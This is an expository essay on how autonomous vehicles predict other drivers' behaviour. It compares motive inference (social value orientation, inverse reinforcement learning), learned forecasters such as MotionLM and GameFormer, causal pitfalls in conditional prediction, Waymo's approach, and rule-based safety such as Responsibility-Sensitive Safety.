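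The AV infers the angle from the braking. To do this, it needs a model of what drivers find rewarding, such as progress, comfort and distance from other cars. Schwarting and colleagues learned this model from recordings of traffic on US Highway 101 by inverse reinforcement learning, a form of inverse planning that looks for the rewards that best explain recorded behaviour. The AV then calculates how a driver would move at each of a range of candidate angles. The closer a calculated path is to the car's actual path, the more likely that angle is. Schwarting and colleagues also describe another way to score each angle, based on how close the actual path comes to being the best one for a driver with that angle. The AV uses the resulting estimate to predict what the car will do next, and updates the estimate as the car moves.

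The calculation is harder than in the maze because the other driver is also responding to the AV. Schwarting and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no driver could do better by changing only their own. They find it by jointly solving the conditions that every driver's best plan must meet. Adjusting each simulated driver's plan to the others in turn until no plan changes is another way to find it, but this can take too long for a moving car. The solution gives the AV both its own plan and a prediction of what the other drivers will do.

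An equilibrium does not always determine who goes first. Wang, Ren and colleagues point out that when two cars meet at a junction without a stop sign, there is one equilibrium in which the first car yields and another in which the second does. It also matters whether drivers choose at the same time. Schwarting and colleagues considered a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves and a follower responds, but concluded that many traffic situations have no clear leader.

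Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Game Wisely*, examined whether drivers act simultaneously or in turn, using 11,879 interactions from six sets of traffic recordings. They counted two drivers as acting simultaneously if their changes of speed began within 0.4 seconds of each other. In one dataset's merges, 59% of pairs acted simultaneously and 37% in turn, compared with 44% and 48% in merges from another dataset, recorded on motorways. When drivers took turns, one usually stayed ahead of the other throughout. Li and colleagues conclude that no single type of game fits all traffic, so the equilibrium that Schwarting and colleagues chose is a reasonable model of only some merges. However, timing is only indirect evidence of how drivers decide, and a driver who moved second was not always responding to the first.

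### The test on 92 merges

Schwarting and colleagues tested their predictions on 92 merges from the Highway 101 recordings, in which cars joined congested traffic from a slip road. They compared four methods by their squared error in predicting the cars' positions, with the error of the simplest method set at 1:

| How the method models drivers | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Each treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes | 1.0 |
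| They respond to each other, and all are egoistic | 0.947 |
| They respond to each other, with the best fixed angle for each interaction | 0.821 |
| They respond to each other, with an angle that is updated throughout | 0.753 |

Most of the improvement came from the angle. Modelling drivers as egoists who respond to each other reduced the squared error by only about 5%, while adding an updated angle brought the reduction to 25%. That 25% corresponds to a drop of about 13% in the typical error in distance. The comparison does not show how well the method does against simple predictors that have no model of motives.

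The test does not directly support the main argument for inferring motives. Schwarting and colleagues expect the approach to work in other kinds of traffic, but they learned the rewards and tested the predictions on recordings of the same road. They also simulated an unprotected left turn, in which the AV waited while two egoistic drivers went past, then turned when a third, altruistic driver slowed down. The researchers had given each simulated driver a fixed angle, so the simulation shows that an AV can use this information if real drivers have fixed angles too. MIT News' *Predicting people's driving personalities* described the system as not yet robust enough for real roads.

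### Disposition or passing intention

The word "personalities" in that headline implies that the angle is a disposition. Schwarting told MIT News that people's tendency to be collaborative or competitive often carries over into their driving. If so, a driver's angle should stay roughly the same, at least during a merge.

The estimated angle seems to track a driver's intention rather than their character. In the merge that Schwarting and colleagues describe in detail, the driver in the main lane starts out egoistic and leaves no room. A few seconds later this driver drops back to let the other car in, and the estimate becomes more prosocial. Once the other car has merged, the driver closes the gap and the estimate returns to egoistic. The driver's character is unlikely to have changed twice in that time. The driver seems instead to have decided to let one car in, done so, and gone back to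 driving normally.

The averages suggest the same thing. Merging drivers had significantly more competitive angles than drivers already on the highway. But everyone who joins from a slip road has to merge, and a minute later they are ordinary highway traffic. Unless competitive people use slip roads more often, the difference probably comes from the task of merging.

Zhou, Peng and Ma (2025) face the same difficulty in *SocialTraj*. They estimate the angle in a similar way and pass it to a diffusion model, a neural network that produces a path by refining random noise step by step. They assume that a driver's SVO stays constant during a short interaction, citing studies of how people move through crowds. Yet they report that updating the estimate makes the predictions noticeably more accurate. Both could be true if the updates only correct early errors in estimating a constant angle, but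 this explanation does not fit the driver on Highway 101 very well.

A changing angle can still be useful. The AV mostly needs to predict what a driver will do in the next few seconds, and an up-to-date measure of how accommodating the driver is being will help with that, whatever its cause. But the change weakens the claim that the angle carries over to later situations. An AV that saw a driver let someone in at the last junction has learned less about what the driver will do at the next one than it would have if the angle measured a stable personality trait.

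Timing is another problem, because Schwarting and colleagues could estimate the angle only when the cars were affecting each other. In a simulated merge with a driver whose true angle was 80°, the estimate was poor while the cars were apart, quickly became accurate as they competed for space, and drifted from the true value afterwards. So by the time the AV has an accurate estimate of how courteous the driver is, it can probably already see whether the driver is braking.

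### Separating style from intention

One response is to estimate disposition and intention separately. *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (Li, Isele and colleagues, 2023) does this for an AV turning left from a stop sign across traffic that does not have to stop. The system classifies each driver as conservative or aggressive, and as currently intending to yield or not. Conservative drivers tend to yield, keep a longer distance from the car in front and prefer lower speeds, so the AV can look for the trait in ordinary driving before it meets the car. The system also predicts each car's path with and without the AV present, and uses the difference to judge which drivers the AV can influence. Li and colleagues report fewer collisions and more completed turns than with other methods, but they tested the system in a simulator they designed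 themselves, with conservative and aggressive drivers built in.

StylePredict (Chandra, Bera and Manocha, 2020) identifies driving styles from recorded traffic. It represents traffic as a network that connects nearby vehicles, and tracks how each vehicle's place in the network changes. A car that weaves through traffic keeps gaining new neighbours, which marks its driver as aggressive. The method labels patterns of driving without modelling what the driver wants, so it is only loosely a case of inferring motives.

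*Hypergame-based Cognition Modeling and Intention Interpretation for Human-Driven Vehicles* (2025) ties style more closely to motives by defining it as a ratio between the weights in a driver's reward function. In one style of driving straight ahead, the weight on position is ten times the weights on speed and acceleration. Automated cars update their estimate of these weights as the human drives. In *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) don't estimate the driver's disposition. They estimate only whether a nearby driver intends to yield or pass during a simulated lane change, and say that the two intentions are still hard to tell apart.

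Style can also refer to the AV's own driving. In Qiu, He and colleagues' *PLAN-S* (2026), for example, a style setting derived from the AV's own movements changes how the AV weighs risks when planning a route. Results like this don't show whether machines can read the style of others.

### Kindness or lack of hurry

Even if a driver's angle were perfectly stable, motion alone might not reveal it. In the example above, braking cost the driver 1, and only drivers above 27° braked. If the driver is in no hurry and braking costs only 0.1, braking is worthwhile when tan(*φ*) is more than 0.05, or at angles above about 2.9°. A driver at 3°, who cares almost nothing about the AV, then brakes just as a kind driver would, and the AV cannot tell whether the driver is considerate or just has time to spare.

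This ambiguity matters when the situation changes, even though the car slows down either way at first. Suppose one driver is in a hurry but kind, with an angle of 40° and a braking cost of 1, and another is unhurried but indifferent, with an angle of 3° and a cost of 0.1. Both brake. If a lorry then comes up close behind each of them, it adds 0.5 to the cost of braking. The kind driver still brakes, because the threshold rises only to 37°, but the indifferent driver faces a threshold of 17° and keeps going. An AV that had mistaken one for the other would have predicted correctly until the lorry appeared. The ambiguity therefore leads to wrong predictions in unfamiliar situations, where inferring motives was supposed to have the advantage.

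A single angle also records only the balance between drivers' concern for themselves and for others, not how strong each concern is. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) gives the example of a reckless driver, who cares little about anyone's safety, including their own, and a selfish driver, who cares a lot about their own safety and little about other people's. Drivers also rarely know where other people are trying to go or how urgently they need to get there. A courteous driver can consider the other driver's safety and comfort, but can only guess how much the other would gain by going first.

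An agent can also mistake another agent's ability for its motive. Wang, Ren and colleagues describe an AV that meets a heavy lorry at a junction. If the AV does not know how slowly the lorry brakes, it will believe the lorry can still stop, misread the driver's intention and may cause a collision.

They also model what the other driver believes about the AV. A driver who keeps going may be aggressive, or may expect the AV to yield. To tell which, the AV needs to estimate how the driver has interpreted the AV's intentions. Their system considers every combination of how aggressive the driver is and how aggressive the driver thinks the AV is, and keeps the combinations that best explain what the driver has just done. In one of their examples, an AV that assumes the driver already understands its intentions has to make an emergency stop, while one that allows for a misunderstanding recognises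 the driver's aggression earlier and yields.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pride and Prejudice*, apply a similar idea to lane changes in the recordings that Schwarting and colleagues used. In their model, drivers are noisily rational and are rewarded for showing what they want and finding out what the other driver wants, as well as for how they move. Adding these two communication rewards to the model reduced its error in predicting mandatory lane changes by up to 20%. The reward for finding out contributed more than the reward for showing, and varied more between drivers. So modelling beliefs seems worthwhile, although each addition gives the model another way to explain the same movement.

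### How much behaviour can reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a person's preferences can't be inferred from behaviour alone. They divide a person into a reward function (what the person wants) and a planner (whatever turns those wants into actions, including biases and mistakes). An observer sees only the actions, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A driver who brakes for an autonomous vehicle may be kind and good at helping, or may be spiteful and so bad at obstructing the vehicle that every attempt helps it.

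Armstrong and Mindermann show that the spiteful explanation is almost as simple as the kind one, if complexity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Adding two minus signs to the program for the competent, kind driver gives the program for the incompetent, spiteful one, so the spiteful explanation can't be rejected as too complicated. Some useless explanations are shorter still, such as one in which the driver wants nothing and simply behaves as observed. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true explanation is probably longer than these because it has to include the details of human irrationality. They do not prove this, and the lengths depend somewhat on the programming language.

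A realistic danger for an AV is that its planner doesn't account for some of the mistakes people make. A model that treats people as noisily rational assumes that their errors are random, but people also err in consistent ways. An AV that models pedestrians this way, for example, will mistake their misjudgement of fast cars for indifference to risk. Habits can also be misread. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, point out that people often do what has worked before without planning, so it would be a mistake always to read their actions as rational plans. A driver who slows at a certain corner every morning may have no current reason to do so.

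Prior knowledge can help narrow down the possible motives. People often agree when they judge each other's motives, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. A machine could start from the same assumptions. Some of these are easy to state for driving, such as that almost nobody wants to crash and most people would rather arrive sooner. They are enough to rule out the spiteful driver, but not to tell a kind driver from an unhurried one. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also shows how to narrow down rewards that change over time by assuming that they change rarely. This assumption would fit a driver who decides once, partway through a merge, to let another car in.

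The other way is to watch the same person in more situations. If the observer knows the costs, a driver who brakes when it costs 0.1 but refuses when it costs 1 must have an angle between about 3° and 27°. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour in a single setting fixes the reward function only up to a term that depends on the person's situation, even when the observer knows how the person plans. For example, assuming that a driver enjoys entering the left lane and equally dislikes leaving it would not change the driving the observer predicts. The survey of preference inference mentioned earlier reports a 2022 proof that predictions can carry over if the environments are different enough, even if the observer never identifies the full reward function.

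Armstrong and Mindermann accept that observing a person in more situations resolves this kind of ambiguity, but not the kind in their proof, because the observer there already knows everything the person would do. An AV faces a more practical limit, since it usually sees an oncoming driver once, for a few seconds. A company with thousands of cars can learn what drivers in general want by watching them in many places, but this gives the AV only a better starting point for inferring what the driver in front of it wants.

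However, the AV may not need the true motive. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims only to find a reward function under which the other agent would respond roughly as it really does, though in some games even this is impossible. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), which is about predicting AI systems in conditions where nobody has observed them, aims to find the set of actions an agent might take, given everything its past behaviour leaves uncertain. For a car at a junction, that set might be "yield or keep going", which would reflect the real uncertainty but would not be enough for the AV to decide whether to turn.

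### What a motive is worth at the left turn

Suppose that the AV could estimate courtesy well. The figures that follow are invented. Half of all oncoming drivers are courteous, and at this junction courteous drivers yield 90% of the time and the others 10%. Before the AV has seen anything, the chance that the next driver will yield is 0.5. The AV then sees the approaching car let someone out of a side street, which a courteous driver is seven times as likely to do. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the driver is courteous rise from 1 to 1 to 7 to 1, a probability of 0.875. The chance that the driver will yield is now:

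0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.80

This is much higher than 0.5, but the AV needed about 0.95 even with a very mild crash penalty of −10. More evidence of courtesy cannot close the gap, because courteous drivers do not always yield. If the AV were certain that the driver was courteous, the chance of yielding would still be only 0.90.

The estimate becomes more useful when the AV combines it with the driver's current behavior. In the earlier example, early braking was 18 times as likely from a driver who was going to yield as from one who was not, and it raised the chance of yielding from 0.5 to just under 0.95. If the AV starts from 0.80 instead, early braking raises the odds from 4:1 to 72:1, a chance of nearly 0.99, and the AV can turn. This assumes that drivers who mean to yield are equally likely to brake early whether or not they are courteous.

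It also requires two separate pieces of evidence. An AV that estimates the angle from the current encounter would infer that the driver is courteous from the braking itself, so it cannot count the braking again as a sign of yielding. If a crash scores −1,000, the AV needs odds of 2,001 to 1. Both cues together fall far short of that, so the AV would have to wait, or edge forward and see how the driver responds.

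## The case for predicting behaviour from data without attributing motives

At the left turn, the AV needs to predict where the oncoming car will be over the next few seconds. On the data-driven view, it can do this without inferring the driver's motives. If the recordings contain thousands of cars that approached a junction at this speed and slowed at this distance, a program can learn how often such cars stopped. It doesn't need an angle to represent the driver's courtesy or a list of things that drivers might want.

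Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, takes a similar position in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). It prefers a few large models to many specialised ones, partly because large models can learn what is relevant from data "rather than brittle human priors". A prior here is an assumption that engineers build in before training, such as that drivers plan efficiently towards a goal. That assumption fails when drivers act out of habit. A model trained on recordings of the corner where a driver slows every morning would simply predict that the car will slow.

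The approach also avoids the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, since it doesn't involve inferring what anyone wants. A predictor that outputs "stop" for both the kind driver and the unhurried one will be right about both. It can also predict, at least on average, what drivers do when a lorry is close behind, the situation in which those two acted differently, if the recordings include enough such cases. They may not, because there are far more combinations of circumstances than anyone can record.

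### From tracks to forecasts

In *MotionLM*, Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023) describe a predictor from Waymo that shows the steps clearly. They trained it on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, whose 103,000 traffic scenes of 20 seconds each yield 1.1 million nine-second examples. In each example, the model receives the first second and predicts the other eight.

The input for that first second is the track of each nearby road user (its position, speed, acceleration and the box it occupies), along with the lanes and the state of the traffic lights. Most predictors represent a pedestrian as a moving object with no limbs or head, which discards the head movements that seem to be an early sign of crossing. *PV-WM* (2026) forecasts the pedestrian's body pose together with the movement of nearby vehicles, in an attempt to keep such detail. A single second of history also leaves out most evidence of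 disposition, such as whether the oncoming car let someone out of a side street a minute ago.

Next, a neural network encodes the scene by turning the tracks, lanes and traffic lights into lists of numbers. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then adjusts each list based on the others, so the numbers for the oncoming car can reflect that its light is about to change or that a cyclist is in front of it. Engineers do not specify which of these relationships matter, because the network learns this during training.

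The model then produces movements much as a language model produces words. Seff and colleagues cut each path into half-second steps and describe each step with one of 169 tokens, which combine 13 possible values along each of two axes. A value of zero means that the car keeps moving as it did in the previous step. Eight seconds of movement by two road users therefore take 32 tokens. Training adjusts the model's settings to make the next recorded move more probable, given the true moves so far. In use, the model draws a move at random according to its probabilities, adds it to the sequence and draws the next one.

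Each full sequence is one possible future. Seff and colleagues draw 512 sequences from each of up to eight separately trained copies of the model, then group similar ones into six representative futures, each with a probability. At the left turn, the oncoming car might stop in one of these futures, keep its speed in another and slow down without stopping in a third.

### What the accuracy scores measure

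Researchers score forecasts by comparing them with what the road users actually did. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted path and the real one, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between them at the last moment. A forecast that is off by 1, 2 and 3 metres at three successive moments has an ADE of 2 metres and an FDE of 3 metres. The miss rate is the share of cases in which no forecast came close enough. When a model predicts several possible paths, benchmarks usually count only the best one, and these scores are called minADE and minFDE. *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) still reports these measures, averaged at three, five and eight seconds.

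For single road users, MotionLM had a minADE of 0.55 metres. This is the error of the best of six forecasts, chosen with hindsight, but an AV has to act before it knows which forecast is best. At the left turn, the AV needs *p*, the chance that the other car will yield, and minADE is the same whether the model gave the correct forecast a probability of 90% or 2%. Mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1, is more useful here because it is higher when a model gives its highest probabilities to the forecasts that turn out to be right. But mAP depends only on how the model ranks its forecasts, so it cannot show whether events with a predicted chance of 1 in 2,000 happen about that often, and an AV at a busy junction has to rely on such probabilities.

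### Why separate forecasts fail

A model that forecasts each road user separately can be right about each of them and wrong about the pair. Suppose the AV is following behind car A, which meets car B at a narrow gap. In the recordings, one car always goes and the other waits, and each is equally likely to be the one that goes. The correct forecast for A alone is a 50% chance of going, and the same is true of B. Multiplying the two forecasts gives the right-hand column:

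| Outcome | Recorded behaviour | Separate forecasts, multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| A goes, B waits | 50% | 25% |
| B goes, A waits | 50% | 25% |
| Both go and collide | 0% | 25% |
| Both wait | 0% | 25% |

A quarter of the predicted futures contain a crash and another quarter contain a standoff, though neither ever occurs in the data. The autonomous vehicle might brake hard to avoid a predicted crash and surprise the driver behind it.

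The error is usually smaller in practice, because even separate forecasts can use everyone's past movements. By the time two cars are close, one of them has often begun to slow. Wang and colleagues argue in their review that drivers spend most of their time reacting to the road rather than to each other. Seff and colleagues compared two versions of MotionLM on pairs of interacting road users. The predicted paths collided 4.0% of the time when the model forecast each road user separately and 2.9% when it forecast them together. On mean average precision for pairs, the joint version scored 0.218, while a rival system that multiplied separate probabilities scored 0.204. The two systems differ in other ways, but the small gap suggests that past movements contain much of the information needed for a forecast.

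Predicting a pair of road users is also much harder than predicting one, whatever method the model uses, because a joint forecast has to be right about both. MotionLM's miss rate was 11% for single road users and 41% for pairs.

### Predicting road users together

MotionLM avoids many imaginary crashes because the predicted road users can respond to each other as the forecast unfolds. The probability of a whole future is a product over every step *t* and every road user *n*:

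P(future | scene) = Π P(move of *n* at step *t* | everyone's earlier moves, scene)

Every half-second, the model draws a move for A and a move for B at the same time, based on everything both have done so far. If A moves forward, B's next draw depends on that move, and B becomes much more likely to wait. A and B can still both set off in the same half-second, because the two draws within it don't depend on each other. Seff and colleagues defend this by noting that drivers generally need at least half a second to release the accelerator after a car ahead brakes.

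*GameFormer* (Huang, Liu and Lv, 2023) instead produces joint forecasts by repetition. Its model first predicts each road user's behaviour independently, then repeatedly revises each prediction using the previous round's forecasts for the others. This follows level-*k* reasoning from game theory, in which a level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1. The model also plans the autonomous vehicle's path. In a test on 400 interactive scenes, the planned path led to a collision in 3.8% of cases without revision, 2.0% after four rounds, and about 2.4% after five or six. Huang and colleagues connect this to the limited depth of human reasoning, but such a small difference across 400 scenes is weak evidence for a claim about psychology.

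GameFormer is not entirely free of assumptions about people's motives. During training, Huang and colleagues penalise forecasts in which road users come too close to each other, which in effect builds in the very safe assumption that people try not to crash. Without this penalty, the model performed much worse, and its collision rate was 4.2% even with all four rounds.

More recent systems combine prediction and planning more closely. *UniMotion* (2026) presents a single framework for simulation, prediction and planning. *MPCFormer* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary physics for each vehicle's own motion and learns from data only how vehicles affect each other. A transformer takes in the scene and produces coefficients. One might represent how much the AV's acceleration will change the movement of the car behind it in the next moment. The planner then takes these reactions into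 account when choosing the AV's movements. On NGSIM, a set of American traffic recordings, the average error was 0.86 metres over five seconds. An engineer can inspect the coefficients to see the predicted strength of one car's effect on another, but not the reason for it.

### When correlation looks like influence

An AV that first forecasts the traffic and then plans around the forecast tends to be too passive. If it forecasts that a gap will close, it waits, even if edging forward would have opened the gap. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) proposes asking instead, "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" The planner can then get a forecast for each of several plans and choose the best plan, as Mustafa and colleagues' planner does. Engineers train a model for this by giving it the actual future path of one car, which stands in for the AV, and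 having it predict the other cars' paths.

The extra input makes the forecasts more accurate, but partly for the wrong reason. Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 encounters at a left turn. In 500, the waiting driver saw that the oncoming driver was already yielding, and turned. In the other 500, the oncoming driver kept going and the waiting driver stayed put. A model trained on these encounters will correctly learn that the oncoming car yielded every time the waiting car turned. If the AV's planner then tests a plan to turn now, the model will predict that the oncoming car will almost certainly yield.

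But the drivers in the recordings turned because the other car was yielding. If the AV turns without checking, about half of the oncoming drivers will not have been going to yield, and avoiding a crash will depend on whether they can brake in time. With *p* at 0.5, the AV should not turn even under the mild crash penalty of −10. But the model's estimate is close to 1, which would exceed almost any threshold. The error is probably worst for the boldest plans, because human drivers tend to carry those out only when they are sure the way is clear.

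In *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) demonstrated the flaw in a simulation where they could find the right answer. A human driver's car and a robot car are each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human's car is travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot car at 5, so the human would arrive first and has the right of way. Both cars normally follow a standard model of driving with some random variation. Tang and colleagues asked what the human would do if the robot car accelerated hard to 10 metres per second.

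A conditional prediction based on how the two cars normally behave together was that if the robot car accelerated as planned, the human would always yield and the cars would never collide. When Tang and colleagues made the robot car carry out the plan, the human sometimes did not yield, and otherwise began to brake much later than predicted. The prediction was wrong because a robot car following the normal rules would be likely to accelerate like this only if the human had happened to slow down, so conditioning on the plan picked out the cases in which the human slowed down.

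### Treating the plan as an intervention

Tang and colleagues propose that the model should treat the AV's plan as an intervention. In the theory of causation, an intervention sets a quantity from outside, whereas an observation only records the value it happened to take. The usual notation marks an intervention with "do":

P(other car's path | AV's path) is not the same as P(other car's path | do(AV's path))

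The first expression describes what other drivers did when a car took this path, while the second describes what they would do if the AV took the path regardless of what they did. The modeller gets from the first to the second by removing the other cars' influence on the AV's movements and keeping the AV's influence on what those cars do later.

This approach requires that a forecast of other road users' next two seconds not depend on what the autonomous vehicle (AV) plans to do after that, because nobody can react to something the AV has not done yet. Recordings can show whether a model meets this requirement. Tang and colleagues tested Trajectron++, a well-known predictor, by dividing the AV's six-second path into three parts and measuring how much each part improved the forecast of the other road users' first two seconds. They used Shapley values, which average each part's contribution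 over the different combinations of parts that the model might receive. The second and third parts should have contributed nothing, but each contributed about a third as much as the first, because an input channel gave the model a summary of the whole plan at the start. When Tang and colleagues closed that channel, the contributions of the later parts fell to practically zero.

Ordinary accuracy scores would not have exposed the leak. Both versions of Trajectron++ had a minADE of 1.61 metres, and the leaking version scored better on how probable its forecast made the true path. Seff and colleagues found something similar with MotionLM, whose mAP score for one road user improved by 3.7% when the other's path was revealed step by step and by 8.2% when the whole path was revealed in advance. They attribute the higher score mostly to forecasts that make no sense as reactions.

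Their example is an AV that has stopped behind another car. In recordings, when the car behind moves off, the car in front has normally moved off already. A model that receives the AV's whole plan may therefore predict that the front car will move out of the way if the AV drives forward. If the AV acted on that prediction, it would run into the front car.

A model that gets the order of events right can still learn false influences. Suppose an oncoming driver waves the turning driver through, and the sensors miss the wave. The turning car starts to move and the oncoming car slows a moment later, so a step-by-step model could learn that edging forward makes people yield. For this reason, Seff and colleagues do not claim that MotionLM identifies causes. The coefficients in MPCFormer may not reflect causes either, because Hu and colleagues also learned them from ordinary driving. Tang and colleagues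 add that a planner may test plans unlike any in the recordings, and recommend a separate module to detect them.

Engineers could learn more clearly how people respond to an AV by having it choose at random between edging forward and waiting, but on public roads this would be most dangerous in the situations where the answer matters most. AV operators have an advantage over researchers who use recordings of human drivers. If an operator logs everything its car's decisions depended on, it can rule out that an unrecorded hand wave prompted the car to go. Its logs are therefore better evidence of how people respond to AVs, but only for manoeuvres the car's planner already allows.

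### How Waymo predicts other road users

In 2021, Waymo's *How we’ve built the World’s Most Experienced Urban Driver* listed two tasks for a self-driving system, to "understand the intentions and predict the movement" of other road users. Waymo's later technical accounts mostly refer to behaviour rather than intentions. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one part of the main model combines camera, laser and radar data for fast reactions. Another part, a vision-language model, interprets images using knowledge learned partly from text and handles rare and complicated scenes. Both feed the World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the self-driving vehicle. A diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) also shows the same decoder producing driving actions and predictions of other agents.

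Neither account explains how the forecasts depend on the AV's plan, so it is unclear whether Waymo corrects for the confusion between correlation and influence. Waymo supplements learned prediction with a separate safety system that checks every proposed path against traffic laws and the limits of physics, and blocks any that violate them or risk a collision. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, criticises competitors' growing reliance on "end-to-end" systems, in which one network turns camera images into steering commands. He points out that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car on the road cannot start again after a mistake.

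Waymo also uses something closer to explicit interpretation in situations where it has little driving data. For example, when a police officer directs traffic by hand at a crash, the car has to work out what the officer means. The vision-language model supplies hints, but it is too slow to control the car, so the faster part of the system does the driving.

Waymo tests the system in simulated traffic that reacts to the AV, because recorded traffic doesn't respond to what the AV does. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator that can show a past drive along a route the car never took, and in which engineers can change how other road users behave. However, the simulated reactions also come from a model, the same one that underlies Waymo's driver and the "Critic" that evaluates the driving. If that model had learned that moving ahead makes others yield, the simulated drivers might yield too, and the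 AV would pass a test it should have failed. Real driving can correct this, and Waymo feeds data from its driverless trips, which now far exceed its manual driving, back into training.

Waymo's cars had driven 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. This is good evidence that a system built largely on learned models can drive safely among people. It is weaker evidence about prediction in particular, because the sensors, maps and safety checks also contribute to the result.

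### Whether the intentions are there anyway

Supporters of inferring motives can object that a good enough predictor already infers them without labelling them. To predict whether an oncoming car will yield, a network probably needs some internal quantity that is higher for cars about to yield, and one could reasonably call this an estimate of the driver's intention. Having such an estimate would count as understanding under Dafoe and colleagues' broad definition.

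A forecast can look as if it came from a system that represents intentions even when the model doesn't represent them. In one of Seff and colleagues' examples, the most likely forecast for a pedestrian considered alone is that they will cross the road, but once the model receives the path of a turning car, it forecasts that they will wait. Huang and colleagues describe a forecast in which a car creeps forward to see what another car will do before turning left. That purpose is part of their description of the forecast. Human drivers do creep forward for that reason, but a model can predict where they will do it without representing the reason.

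The names engineers give to parts of a model don't establish whether it represents intentions. Some predictors use "intention points", which are fixed reference points that help them produce varied paths. MotionLM has no built-in variable for intention, and its different futures come entirely from random draws. A network may still develop such a variable during training.

Researchers can look for a representation of motive in the network by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish drivers who will yield from those who will not, using only the network's internal numbers. Success would prove little by itself, because a network that forecasts yielding must contain that forecast somewhere, and a car's speed and distance already help predict yielding. Evidence of a motive would require a further test. For example, a researcher might find a quantity that separates kind drivers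 from unhurried ones, change it, and check whether the forecast changes correctly when a lorry comes up behind. That would show that the network uses something that carries over between situations, which supporters of explicit inference say is the advantage of motives.

Tests that vary a model's inputs are less direct, but they show how misleading accuracy can be. Trajectron++ appeared to anticipate how people would react to the autonomous vehicle, but some of that skill came from having the vehicle's future motion as an input. Tang and colleagues' test builds on work by Makansi and colleagues, who used Shapley values to measure how much predictors rely on social cues. Wang and colleagues cite that work for the observation that a pedestrian on a pavement usually has no effect on other pedestrians, unlike a player in a sports match. If a network is trained mainly on people who don't affect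 each other, representing their intentions towards one another would do little to improve its predictions.

Engineers also have trouble checking an intention, whether a network represents it implicitly or a program states it as a number, because no sensor can confirm that a driver stopped out of kindness. The car's sensors can confirm within eight seconds whether a forecast of position was right. Waymo's model converts some of its internal information into a structured form that other parts of the system can check, and Waymo's examples are objects, their attributes and the layout of the road.

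## The case for safety rules and explicit signals instead of guesses

An autonomous vehicle (AV) can estimate the chance that an oncoming driver will yield by inferring the driver's motives or by learning from recordings, but if the estimate is wrong, somebody may die. Some engineers therefore want safety to depend on such estimates as little as possible. An AV can instead follow a rule that keeps it safe for any reasonable behaviour by the other driver, and engineers can check the rule before the car goes on the road. Road users can also tell each other what they are about to do, since a message can be clearer than an indirect cue.

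A simple rule for the left turn could work as follows, with invented figures. The AV needs four seconds to turn and clear the oncoming lane. The other car is travelling at 50 km/h, and the AV assumes that it will not accelerate at more than 2 metres per second squared (m/s²), so it can cover at most 72 metres in that time. If the AV turns only when the car is farther away than that, it makes no difference what the driver intends or whether they are paying attention, and the calculation does not involve *p*.

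### What test driving cannot establish

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, argue that testing alone can't show that a self-driving car is safe enough. By their figures, human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours, and they think the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing a rate of one per billion hours takes at least a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph. Even that is weak evidence, because a car with exactly that accident rate has about a 37% chance of driving a billion hours without a fatal accident. Engineers also have to repeat the test whenever they change the planning software.

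Waymo's 270 million driverless miles are nine times the 30 million this argument requires for comparison with human drivers, but less than 1% of the 30 billion required for the thousandfold target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that simulation does not solve the problem, because a simulator that is accurate for one planner may still fail to show how people would react to an odd manoeuvre by the next. The thousandfold target is only their assumption, though, and the public already rides in driverless cars with much less evidence than that target would require.

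### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Their alternative is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. It formalises five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take the right of way unless others give it, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another. RSS is meant to ensure that the AV never causes an accident, though it may still be in one that someone else causes. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with permission to drive assertively, and notes that each society decides for itself where assertive driving becomes aggressive.

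The rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum following distance:

*d* = *vᵣρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*vᵣ* + *ρa*)² / 2*b*ₘᵢₙ − *v*_f² / 2*b*ₘₐₓ

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The terms are:

- *vᵣ* and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- *ρ* is the rear car's response time, before it starts to brake.
- *a* is the most that the rear car might accelerate during that time.
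- *b*ₘᵢₙ is the least that the rear car will then brake.
- *b*ₘₐₓ is the hardest that the front car will brake.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, and the third gives the distance it then needs to stop. The last term is the front car's stopping distance, which the rear car can also use.

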